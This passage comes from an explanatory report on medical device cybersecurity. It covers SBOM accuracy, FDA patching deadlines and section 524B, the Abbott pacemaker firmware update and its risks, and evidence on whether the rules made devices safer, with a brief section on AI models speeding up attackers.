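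With lock files, the two tools agreed perfectly with each other and with the correct answers across four programming languages. But those answers came from the same lock files, so the test showed that the tools could read the files accurately, not that the files matched the software in a finished product. Lock files are also less useful for much medical device software, which is often written in C or C++ without a standard package manager.

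The same study suggests that accurate SBOMs will still produce many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose 16 projects and examined by hand all 113 vulnerabilities that two scanners had reported. They confirmed nine, a false alarm rate of 92%. In most of the other cases, the project included a flawed package but never used the flawed part. Checking which functions each program called cut the list to 42 alerts without losing any of the nine. The sample was small and excluded projects with 20 or more reported vulnerabilities, so 92% is not a reliable estimate for software in general. The result still shows why a hospital would want VEX statements.

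Neither study covered medical devices. A manufacturer can correct a tool's output by hand, and has more reason to do so for an FDA submission than a volunteer has for a free software project. The SBOMs that the FDA receives may therefore be much better than those in the studies. Still, CISA seems too optimistic when it says in its 2026 baseline that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate." CISA credits technological progress since 2021, but Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in agreement between tools from 2024 to 2025.

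### Do hospitals use them?

Most of the evidence on hospitals comes from surveys by companies that sell security products, and is more about security in general than SBOMs. RunSafe Security surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany for its 2026 index. According to 24x7's *Hospitals reject more medical devices, cybersecurity index finds*, 84% of organisations included cybersecurity requirements in their purchasing, and 56% had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. Hospitals that care about security when buying devices have a reason to ask for SBOMs, but the survey doesn't show how many search those SBOMs when a new advisory appears.

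Another vendor, Asimily, surveyed heads of information security at North American hospitals. BetaNews' *Hospitals struggle with visibility of connected medical devices* reports that 43% named getting complete visibility of their devices as the problem they most wanted to solve, and 15% had no clear process for dealing with device vulnerabilities. A hospital that doesn't know which devices it owns gets much less use from an SBOM, because it has no inventory to match the list against.

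### A map for attackers, an unread list and no fix

Some critics worry that an SBOM helps attackers by showing which components a device contains and therefore which known flaws to try. The concern has some basis, since hospital security teams in NTIA's first trial noticed that the lists revealed possible attacks that they could use in their own testing. But a capable attacker can often identify components without an SBOM by examining the device, as the researchers who found URGENT/11 did. The list probably saves more work for a hospital than for an attacker, because the hospital has to check every model it owns and the attacker needs only one. Manufacturers can also limit who sees the list. CISA accepts such limits as long as authorised customers can still share the data and load it into trusted security tools.

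The objection that nobody will read the lists is harder to answer. A large hospital may have analysts and software to search them, but a small one may have neither. Carmody and colleagues argue that SBOMs also help manufacturers keep track of their components, and could let regulators see how widely a flaw has spread. This is a good reply, because one manufacturer that searches its own records can warn every hospital with an affected pump, provided it keeps the list up to date and acts on it. Carmody and colleagues were arguing for SBOMs, and some worked for device or security companies. They acknowledged that there was little published data on the use of SBOMs in healthcare.

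Finally, an SBOM doesn't fix the flaws it helps identify. For a device a hospital already owns, it may only confirm the need for a patch that nobody has made. Armis, the security company that discovered URGENT/11, reported in December 2020 that 97% of the affected industrial devices it had identified remained unpatched. The figure comes from a vendor and does not cover medical devices specifically, but it shows that owners can leave a flaw in place long after its discovery. Supporters reply that a hospital that knows about a flaw can disconnect the device or restrict its network access while waiting for a patch. A buyer can also use the end-of-support dates to ask, before signing a contract, who will replace a component when its supplier stops supporting it.

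## Patching devices already in use

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

A manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability in its devices has to decide how urgently to fix it. The main guidance is the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which applies to all marketed devices that contain software, however old. The FDA recommends rating how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly that could hurt a patient.

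The FDA suggests that manufacturers rate exploitability with a standard tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the device over a network or has to touch it, how complex the attack is and whether a working exploit already exists. Manufacturers can rate severity on five levels, from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death).

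The manufacturer then combines the two ratings in a grid. The risk is controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled otherwise. The FDA acknowledges that some vulnerabilities fall near the boundary, but it wants manufacturers to put every one in one category or the other. It offers an example grid and lets each manufacturer set its own process.

The same flaw can be a controlled risk in one device but not in another. Two of the FDA's examples involve an unused communication port that the manufacturer left open. One device has a design feature that stops strangers from loading software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the risk is controlled. The other device lacks this feature, so the risk is uncontrolled. A flaw that exposes only patients' records would normally count as controlled, because the FDA's definition of patient harm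 covers physical injury and death but not loss of privacy.

### The 30-day and 60-day limits

If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can fix the flaw in a routine update. The update usually doesn't need FDA review beforehand, and the manufacturer doesn't have to report it as a correction.

If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix it as quickly as possible. Federal regulations also require it to report the correction to the FDA, as it would for many recalls. But the FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting rule if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

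- There are no known deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, the manufacturer tells its customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- It actively participates in an organisation that shares information on threats to medical devices, such as Health-ISAC, and gives that organisation its notices to customers.

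The interim protections are called compensating controls. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no patch ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. This controls the risk temporarily, but the device can't stay offline permanently, so the manufacturer distributes a patch by day 60.

Relief from reporting gives manufacturers a reason to act quickly and share what they know, since a report might look like an admission of a defect. However, the manufacturer decides whether the risk is controlled, and if it decides that it is, neither the deadlines nor the reporting rule applies. A manufacturer that misses day 60 loses the relief and has to report, but being late does not in itself break the law. A manufacturer can also meet the second deadline by distributing a fix, even if some devices have not yet received it.

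### Section 524B's two clocks

Section 524B turned part of this advice into a legal duty for cyber devices. Manufacturers must make patches available for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must do so as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update.

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA explains that a known vulnerability can be "unacceptable" even if it presents only a controlled risk, so a manufacturer can't put off a patch indefinitely just because the flaw is unlikely to hurt anyone today. The term is confusing because the 2016 guidance defines a controlled risk as acceptable.

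The statute doesn't specify a number of days for either deadline. The manufacturer proposes the length of its regular cycle and justifies it mainly on the basis of risk. The FDA contrasts a connected thermometer, which could do little harm directly, with a surgical robot, which could do a lot. But it warns that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices on the same network, so a cheap and simple product doesn't automatically justify a slow cycle.

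This flexibility is sensible for products that differ so much, but it makes lateness hard to prove. An outsider can tell whether a manufacturer took more than 60 days, but would need to know a lot about the device to tell whether the manufacturer acted "as soon as possible". The statute also requires manufacturers only to make patches available, so someone else may still have to install them. The largest update of heart implants so far shows how much can depend on installation.

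### The Abbott pacemaker update

In August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report, Abbott released new firmware for St. Jude's pacemakers. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) reported that about 465,000 of the affected pacemakers were in the United States. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the total at three-quarters of a million.

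The firmware limited the commands a pacemaker would accept by radio, and an outside security firm verified that it addressed the flaws, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The most serious flaw, in the pacemaker's authentication, had a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker would have needed to be close to the patient and highly skilled, and there was no public exploit code.

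Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, explains the procedure. An Abbott representative first updated the clinic's programming device. A clinician then held a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes while the new firmware loaded. During this time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats per minute. Afterwards the clinician checked that the old settings had returned.

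Abbott warned that the update itself could go wrong, and gave failure rates from its earlier firmware updates. If all 465,000 US patients had received the update and the same rates had applied, the expected results would have been:

| Problem | Earlier rate | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
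| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The first problem leaves the patient in roughly the same position as before the update, and a clinician can usually correct the second by re-entering the settings. The third could kill a patient whose heart doesn't beat adequately without pacing. Abbott therefore advised doctors to consider updating these patients' pacemakers where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available. It advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution, and suggested that doctors discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit.

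### When is the update worth the risk?

The update is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The break-even point is the chance of an attack at which the two are equal:

Break-even attack risk = (chance of a failed update × harm from a failed update) ÷ (harm from an attack × share of attacks the update prevents)

Suppose that a complete loss of function is the only update failure that matters, that it does as much harm as a successful attack, and that the update stops every attack. The update then prevents as much harm as it causes if each pacemaker's risk of a successful attack over its remaining life is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. That is 14 successful attacks among the 465,000 patients, or two a year if the pacemakers had an average of seven years left.

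The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Break-even risk per patient | Attacks among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.003% | 14 |
| The update prevents only half of attacks | 0.006% | 28 |
| Lost settings also count, at a tenth of the harm of lost function | 0.0053% | 25 |
| A failed update does a tenth of the harm of an attack | 0.0003% | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to Abbott's advice. A patient who depends on the pacemaker has more to lose from both a failed update and an attack that stops the pacing. But the update can take place in a hospital with backup equipment, while an attack could happen anywhere. Updating these patients' pacemakers there is therefore worthwhile at a much lower risk of attack than it would be without that equipment.

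Nobody knew the real risk of attack. Abbott and the FDA had no reports of anyone attacking these pacemakers, and 14 successful attacks would have been a lot for a method that required skill and proximity. But update failures would affect patients individually, while a single exploit might work on every pacemaker of the same model. A one-in-1,000 chance of a campaign that harmed 14,000 patients also gives an expected 14 victims. Attackers had to be near each patient, which made such a campaign unlikely in 2017, though perhaps not so unlikely that a doctor could ignore it.

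CISA told doctors to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of the update and decide for themselves. This was reasonable, since the calculation gives no strong reason to rush patients into clinics, and a doctor and patient could disagree without either making a mistake.

### Three quarters of devices went without the update

In April 2018 Abbott extended the programme to 11 families of implantable defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). More than 350,000 of these devices were in patients, according to JD Supra. The firmware also added an alert for sudden battery drain, a fault unrelated to security, which gave patients another reason to accept the update.

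Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported the results of about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Complications followed about 130 of the updates (0.032%). Most of these were discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 patients (0.004%) needed further surgery, and about one (0.0002%) suffered major harm such as fainting.

These figures are reassuring, but they don't show that the original estimates were too high. Abbott's 2017 rates covered device malfunctions, including incomplete updates that might not affect the patient, while the 2019 rates covered complications. The figure for further surgery is close to the 0.003% that Abbott gave for complete loss of function. Abbott also collected and published the data itself, and had an interest in encouraging more doctors to perform the update.

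*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites as good news a study in which 25% of patients received Abbott's firmware update at their next clinic visit and none lost pacing. It was good news compared with surgery to replace hundreds of thousands of implants, but in September 2019, two years after the first release, about three quarters of Abbott's active devices still had the old firmware.

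Elsevier's press release *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) gives a figure of 24%, which may come from the same period. It describes a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues about a woman whose Abbott defibrillator shocked her twice when she had no symptoms. Her bedside monitor had received its security patch, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. When the monitor connected and disconnected several times in a short period, the defibrillator treated this as a possible attack and switched to its backup mode, which shocks any heart rhythm faster than 146 beats per minute. She had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, at more than 150 beats per minute.

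The doctors could not be certain of the cause, because the defibrillator recorded no heart trace in backup mode and this was the first reported case of its kind. Still, almost three quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same combination of old firmware and a patched monitor. The break-even calculation assumes that nothing else changes when a device is left unpatched, but here patching the monitor seems to have made the defibrillator less safe. For these patients, declining the firmware update was risky even without an attacker.

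### Who has to act

Several parties have to act before a patch protects a patient. If the flaw is in a component the manufacturer bought, the supplier may have to fix it first. The manufacturer then writes or adapts the patch, tests it on the device and distributes it, sometimes after FDA review. The hospital has to notice the announcement, find the affected devices and take them out of use while it updates them. For an implant, a clinician also has to recommend the update, and the patient has to agree to it and come in for it.

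Any of them may have a good reason to wait. A hospital can't easily take a pump away from a patient who is receiving a drug, and a cardiologist may see little benefit in fixing a flaw that nobody has exploited. Pacemaker-dependent patients were less likely to receive Abbott's update, which is understandable given the harm a failure could do them. Some organisations may not understand the warning. Groups representing healthcare providers and patients told GAO about difficulty understanding federal notices about vulnerabilities and not knowing whom to contact for help.

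Abbott patched its bedside monitors remotely, without anyone having to do anything, and the patch reached nearly 100% of those in active use, compared with about a quarter of the implants. Updating an implant required a clinic visit, which is probably a large part of the difference, since the company and the set of security problems were the same. But patients also had less reason to refuse the monitor patch, because a monitor that failed during the update would not stop their heart, and the monitor figure leaves out those that patients had unplugged.

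Implants shouldn't necessarily accept remote updates. Accepting them would give attackers another route into a pacemaker, and if an update failed, the patient might be alone at home. Remote updates are much easier to justify for an infusion pump on a hospital shelf, as long as the pump checks who sent the update and staff choose when to install it.

### Why legacy devices escape

Section 524B does little for legacy devices, because its duties apply only when a manufacturer makes a new premarket submission. A manufacturer that stopped changing a pump in 2015 has no reason to make another submission for it. The 2016 guidance covers older devices but isn't binding.

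Some old devices can't accept a patch. When Abbott updated its defibrillators' firmware in 2018, it offered the option of turning off radio communication in those that couldn't take the update, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA warnings. This blocks attacks by radio but presumably also ends radio monitoring from home, so the patient gives up a medical benefit for security.

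Other devices become legacy devices when their manufacturer, or the supplier of a component, stops supporting them. The FDA recommends that manufacturers of new devices announce in advance when support will end and have a process for transferring the risk to users. Hospitals would then know what risk they were accepting, but they usually can't write patches themselves because they don't have the source code.

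A hospital can restrict the device's connections or replace it. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a hospital network in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*. Their measure of exposure was 56% higher when the parts of the network were closely connected than when they were separated. Most of the team worked for a security vendor, and the team chose the model's numbers itself, so the result illustrates the benefit of separation but doesn't measure it. The researchers also cautioned that cutting off a device during treatment could interrupt care.

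Replacing a device is the only complete solution, and it is expensive. Phil Englert, director of medical device security at Health-ISAC, told HealthTech (2026) that hospitals should find out where their risks are and include security when they plan replacements. This is good advice for hospitals that can afford replacements, but in one that can't, a working scanner with an outdated operating system may still be better for patients than no scanner.

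### AI and the time available to patch

These delays matter more if attackers work faster, and in late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI could help them do so. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into this one without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

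The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network's builders had secured it and had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and developing working exploits for them, with no human involved.

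Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of one of the two models, reached a somewhat more cautious conclusion. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This offers hospitals limited reassurance, since an infusion pump running unpatched software from 2015 is not a hardened target. Neither evaluation tested medical devices. The danger is greater for devices that an attacker can reach over a hospital network than for most implants, because an attacker using an AI model would still need a radio transmitter near the patient's chest.

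Developers can refuse suspicious requests and ban users when they run the models themselves. They have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that past gaps don't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. But if the gap stays near six or seven months, it is shorter than the year between the Muddy Waters report and Abbott's pacemaker firmware, and much shorter than the two years in which only a quarter of devices received an update.

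Faster attackers also make the ratings used to decide how urgent a patch is less reliable. CISA's 2017 advisory described the pacemaker flaws as requiring high skill to exploit. If an AI model can readily supply that skill, a vulnerability can move from controlled to uncontrolled risk without any change to the device. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers revise their plans when new threats appear, but a manufacturer that rated a flaw in 2024 may not think to rate it again. A regular patching cycle that seemed justified then may now be too slow. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target devices before they are updated.

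Manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and to write patches sooner. This should help most with new products, because the manufacturer can fix a flaw before sale. For devices already in use, a patch written sooner may still have to wait for a clinic appointment or for a pump to be disconnected from a patient.

More discoveries would also mean more updates, and each update carries a risk. If Abbott had updated all 465,000 pacemakers ten times, with a 0.003% chance of complete failure each time, about 140 patients would have lost pacing, compared with about 14 from a single update. Combining several fixes in one update reduces that risk but leaves the earliest flaws open for longer. Hospitals can sometimes avoid this tradeoff for networked devices by restricting their connections on the day of the warning and installing the patch when it is ready. Patients with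 implants have fewer options, so it matters more for them that the manufacturer finds flaws before the device is implanted.

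## Whether the rules made devices safer

### What would count as success

If security rules work, new devices should have fewer exploitable flaws, manufacturers should fix flaws faster, and hospitals should own fewer unsupported devices. Fewer patients should also be harmed, which is the purpose of the other three results. Longer FDA submissions count as success only if they lead to one of these results.

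A good test would compare similar devices that the FDA authorised before and after October 2023, when it began refusing submissions that lacked the required security information. The same testers would try to break into both groups without knowing which was which. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* that the effect of current guidance on device security had "yet to be evaluated".

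Any effect would also take years to show up in hospitals. Suppose a hospital replaces a tenth of its devices each year, so by late 2026 it has replaced about three in ten since the statute took effect. If all the new devices had passed the stricter review and had half as many exploitable flaws as the old ones, the hospital's total number of flaws would have fallen by only 15%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because manufacturers can keep selling models that the FDA authorised before then.

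### Counting warnings and recalls

In *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Vidya Menon analysed the 18 security warnings on the FDA's website from June 2013 to January 2025, and classed 17 of them as high severity. Menon concluded that warnings had increased notably over time, but the dates support this only up to 2022. There were three warnings in each of 2019, 2021 and 2022, then none for 28 months until January 2025.

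The gap is weak evidence that section 524B made devices safer, because most of the warnings concerned devices already on sale, to which the statute largely does not apply. The FDA also chooses which flaws deserve a warning, and with so few warnings, a change in the agency's habits could easily produce a gap of this length. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the July 2015 advice to stop using Hospira's Symbiq pump.

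Recalls are also hard to interpret. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) reviewed 1,845 recalls. About a third involved devices with computers, but only 31 involved devices capable of wireless communication. They also searched FDA databases and found only one event specifically linked to security or privacy. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) described security recalls as "no longer uncommon". This could mean that devices got worse, that more of them were connected, or that people had started looking for flaws. A system that worked would probably produce more recalls in its early years.

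### Would the guidance have prevented known flaws?

Ostermann and colleagues took ten prominent device vulnerabilities from *Security vulnerabilities in healthcare* (Mejía-Granda, Fernández-Alemán and colleagues, 2023) and checked on paper whether following the FDA's 2023 premarket guidance or its EU counterpart would have dealt with each one. The FDA's guidance covered all ten, but the EU's did not explicitly cover three, all of which involved credentials built permanently into the software.

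They then checked whether FDA and EU guidance covered the ten most common types of weakness in medical devices. The FDA's guidance covered three of these only by implication: exposed information, poor checking of inputs and unrestricted file uploads. The EU's covered five only by implication.

The team concluded that guidance is not enough unless manufacturers follow it well. This seems right, though some of the vulnerabilities were older than the guidance, so their manufacturers had not necessarily ignored it. The researchers also judged the guidance's coverage themselves and looked only at known flaws. They showed that the FDA is asking for roughly the right things, but not that devices have improved as a result.

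Repeating an earlier study could help show whether the rules made devices safer. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* (Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi, 2023) found that attackers could remotely exploit 42% of the flaws it analysed, and that 92% required only a low-complexity attack. If the same analysis of devices authorised since October 2023 gave much lower figures, that would be decent evidence that the statute helped.

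### What FDA reviewers send back

When a submission is inadequate, the FDA can send a deficiency letter asking for more information. Naomi Schwartz wrote in *FDA is issuing deficiency letters* (2024) that a "large proportion" of manufacturers received such letters in 2023, and that the number and type of security deficiencies were new. Schwartz did not give a rate. Schwartz works for Medcrypt, a company that helps manufacturers respond to the letters.

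The evidence on what the letters contain is slightly better. Espinosa's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* reviews more than 30 letters that clients of the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber had received by August 2026. The SBOM came up in 90%, usually because it lacked details such as when support for a component would end. In one letter, the FDA questioned components that were ten and sixteen years past the end of support. Security testing came up in 70%, the security risk assessment in 60% and the threat model in 40%. In 30%, the manufacturer had rated attacks by how likely they were instead of how easy they would be.

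These are not failure rates for submissions in general. Espinosa, who runs the consultancy, included only letters that raised security problems, so submissions that satisfied the FDA at once are missing. All the letters also went to firms that had hired the consultancy.

Still, the letters show that reviewers do more than check whether a document exists. They rejected an automated scan for known flaws that a manufacturer had presented as a penetration test, and an argument that a wireless, cloud-connected device didn't need a penetration test. A real test could expose a flaw that the manufacturer then has to deal with, whereas completing an SBOM may change only the paperwork.

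In 2018, before the statute, the health department's inspector general found that FDA reviewers often asked for missing information when security documents were inadequate, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The main change may be that the FDA can now cite a statute when a manufacturer objects. Figures for how many submissions received security deficiencies each year, and how many devices changed as a result, would largely settle how much difference the statute made, but only the FDA could supply them.

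### Slow fixes and unsupported devices

In June 2019 the FDA warned that an unauthorised person could change the settings of some of Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps. No update could fix the problem, so Medtronic recalled 11 models. Jay Radcliffe had sent unauthorised commands to a Medtronic pump on stage eight years earlier. St. Jude took only five months to patch its monitor. Both cases predate section 524B, and there seem to be no comparable figures on how long manufacturers have taken to address flaws since then.

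Nobody knows how many unsupported devices hospitals have, either, so nobody can tell whether the number is falling. Nastassia Tamari, who led the FDA's device security division, told MedTech Dive in 2024 that there was no reliable count of these legacy devices, and that regulators needed to understand the size of the problem before they could write effective policy. Kevin Fu, the FDA's former device security director, said legacy devices ran "everything from Windows 10 to Windows 95".

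The most quoted statistic comes from Cynerio, a company that sells security products for connected hospital equipment. In September 2022 the FBI cited its finding that, as of that January, 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. That figure includes equipment that isn't medical, and the SBOM studies found that known vulnerabilities are not always exploitable. Even if the true figure were half as high, hospitals would have a serious problem. But a single estimate from before the statute can't show whether the statute helped.

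### GAO's 2023 review

The law that contained section 524B also called for a review of device security, which GAO published as *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023). GAO examined 11 federal agencies and interviewed 25 organisations representing manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. It reported that incidents affecting medical devices had occurred but were "not common". It relied partly on a Department of Health and Human Services study, which found no sign in the available data that device vulnerabilities were among the most common ways into hospital systems.

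In the interviews, none of the six manufacturers reported difficulty getting federal help with vulnerabilities, but 14 of the other 19 organisations did. Eight of the 14 had trouble understanding the government's notices, and six did not always know whom to contact or what help existed. Manufacturers have regulatory staff who deal with the FDA regularly, while a small hospital that uses their devices may have no such contact.

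In two modest recommendations, GAO told the FDA and CISA to update their 2018 agreement on working together, and it has since confirmed that they did. The audit provided little evidence about the effect of section 524B, because it ran from March to December 2023 and the FDA did not begin refusing incomplete submissions until October. FDA officials told the auditors that it was too early to know whether the agency needed more powers.

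GAO also noted that the FDA generally does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain their devices, a limit that more time will not remove. A hospital can keep an MRI scanner for decades after its manufacturer stops supplying updates, and the hospital decides whether to separate it from the rest of the network.

### Contec's patient monitors

On 30 January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese manufacturer Contec that another company also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. CISA had found that the monitor, once online, sent patient data to an internet address fixed in its software and could fetch and run files from there. The FDA told users to disconnect the monitor from networks and, if they needed its remote monitoring features, to stop using it. The agency knew of no injuries or deaths connected with the flaws.

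CISA called the function a backdoor. Researchers at the security company Claroty disagreed. They thought poor design was more likely than malice, because the product's manual suggested that address for a hospital's own server. The distinction matters for judging the manufacturer, but a hospital would have to disconnect the monitor either way.

The CMS8000 was on the market before section 524B was enacted, since CISA had published an advisory on other flaws in it in September 2022, so the case is not a fair test of the statute. But it shows how premarket review could miss a similar problem today. FDA reviewers rely mainly on the manufacturer's documents, so a manufacturer that omitted a connection from its diagrams, deliberately or not, might get the device through unless a tester watched its network traffic. Review before sale did not prevent the problem in Contec's device, and the government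 found it by examining the product.

### Illumina and the False Claims Act

In July 2025 the genetic sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from anyone who makes false claims for federal payment. Whistleblowers can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A former Illumina manager alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities in its sequencing products while selling them to federal agencies. The FDA had warned in June 2022 that flaws in some Illumina instruments could affect patients' results.

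Illumina did not admit liability, so the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. It also provides little evidence about section 524B, because the case relied on the FDA's older quality rules and did not mention the new statute, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained. The firm expects section 524B to make such cases easier, because manufacturers now make explicit statements to the FDA about security. Failing to maintain the required security processes is also now a prohibited act.

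Manufacturers usually know much more about a device's flaws than the FDA does. The False Claims Act addresses this weakness in regulation by giving employees who have seen internal test results a financial reason to come forward. The government also did not have to show that anyone had exploited the flaws. But such cases take years and are possible only when federal money was spent. A large settlement may make other manufacturers more careful, though it does not patch the instruments already in laboratories.

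### The recalls and company attacks of 2026

The FDA continued to act on newly found flaws in 2026. Patel and colleagues list three cases involving GE HealthCare products. A flaw in Portrait Core, a patient monitoring system, could let an attacker disrupt monitoring or alarms. One in Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays medical images, could expose passwords and let someone alter data. The third affected the AW Server used with some CT scanners. Judging whether these cases count against section 524B requires knowing which products had gone through the new review. Recalls of older products may even show that manufacturers have become better at looking for flaws.

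Criminals also attacked the manufacturers. In August 2026 a cyberattack disrupted order processing and shipping at Boston Scientific, which makes heart implants among many other products, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Cyberattack Causes Global Disruption at Boston Scientific*. CBS News reported in *Boston Scientific says a cyberattack is disrupting its global operations* (2026) that the company was still working out the extent of the damage. Snape (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts Boston Scientific as medtech incidents mount*, described it as one of a series of attacks on the industry, and Reuter (2026), in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed's The MedTech Conference*, called 2026 a year "marked by high-profile cyberattacks".

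Patel and colleagues note that the Boston Scientific attack also prevented some patients with heart devices from starting remote monitoring. This did not require breaking into an implant. Section 524B does not set general security standards for a manufacturer's warehouses or ordering software. Premarket review was never meant to prevent the safety problem that arises when a hospital can't get a replacement pacemaker.

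### Has an attack on a device harmed a patient?

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone injuring a patient by deliberately attacking their medical device, although researchers have repeatedly shown since the 2008 defibrillator study that such attacks are possible.

Ransomware has done much more damage. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Normally about three in 100 of these patients die in hospital, but about four in 100 died among those already admitted when an attack began. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out patients without Medicare, and it can't identify which individuals would otherwise have lived.

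Proving that a cyberattack harmed a particular patient is very hard. In September 2020, ransomware forced University Hospital Düsseldorf to turn away emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away. This delayed her treatment by roughly an hour, and she died. Many news reports called hers the first death from ransomware. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but could not establish that the delay had killed her, because she was so ill that she might have died anyway.

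Medical devices can stop working in these attacks even if nobody targets them. Chad Waters of the safety organisation ECRI told MedTech Dive that an MRI scanner can be in the "blast radius" of an attack on a hospital's network. Axel Wirth of Medcrypt added that an attacker looking for an old Windows computer may not realise it is part of a medical device. Treatment can also stop when the devices are untouched. In 2021 an attack on the cloud service of Elekta, which supplies radiotherapy equipment and software, interrupted cancer treatment at several healthcare organisations.

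The rules on patches and component lists do more against this kind of harm than the other device rules. But hospitals have to provide much of the protection, through backups, separated networks and staff who have practised working without computers.

### Why are there no known attacks?

The rules may have prevented some attacks on patients by leading manufacturers to add authentication and encryption, but they are probably not the main reason that no attacks are known. None were known between 2008 and 2014 either, when the FDA had no premarket security guidance and researchers were showing that implants and pumps accepted commands from unauthorized people. Many vulnerable devices also remained in use long afterwards, and nobody is known to have attacked the devices the rules didn't cover.

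Another explanation is that researchers and journalists overstated the threat. Most criminals want money, and shutting down a hospital's network is a more obvious way to get it than changing one patient's insulin dose. Attacks on many implants also require the attacker to be near the patient, and someone with a personal motive for murder has simpler methods. This explanation fits the record best so far. The flaws could still do harm, because attackers' motives can change and AI models are reducing the skill an attack requires.

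Harm may also go undetected. A patient whose pump delivers too much of a drug may look like a patient who has become sicker, and GAO found in 2012 that adverse event reports were poorly suited to revealing attacks. The absence of known cases is more reassuring if people usually recognise attacks. If they recognised half of all attacks, the chance of missing five out of five would be 3%. If they recognised one in 100, the chance of missing 100 out of 100 would be 37%. These figures assume that each attack is equally hard to spot. A campaign against many patients would be easier to notice, so undetected harm is more plausible as a few scattered cases than as a mass attack.

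Better evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. Hospitals could put decoy devices on their networks to record what attackers try, and investigators could routinely examine devices after unexplained deaths and malfunctions.

| Evidence | If the rules worked | If the threat was overstated | If harm goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on decoy devices | Frequent attempts to change treatment, which fail mainly on newer models | Few attempts to change treatment | Some successful attempts to change treatment |
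| Examination of real devices | Tampering mainly in older models | Almost no tampering in old or new models | Tampering that nobody had reported |

More than one explanation could be true, since targeted attacks could be rare and still sometimes go unnoticed. The examinations would also be useful only if devices recorded who connected and what commands they sent, which many old devices don't. In some of the deficiency letters Espinosa reviewed, regulators asked manufacturers of new devices to tell users where security logs are stored and in what format, so that investigators can use them after an incident.

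## How faults in clinical AI models differ from software vulnerabilities

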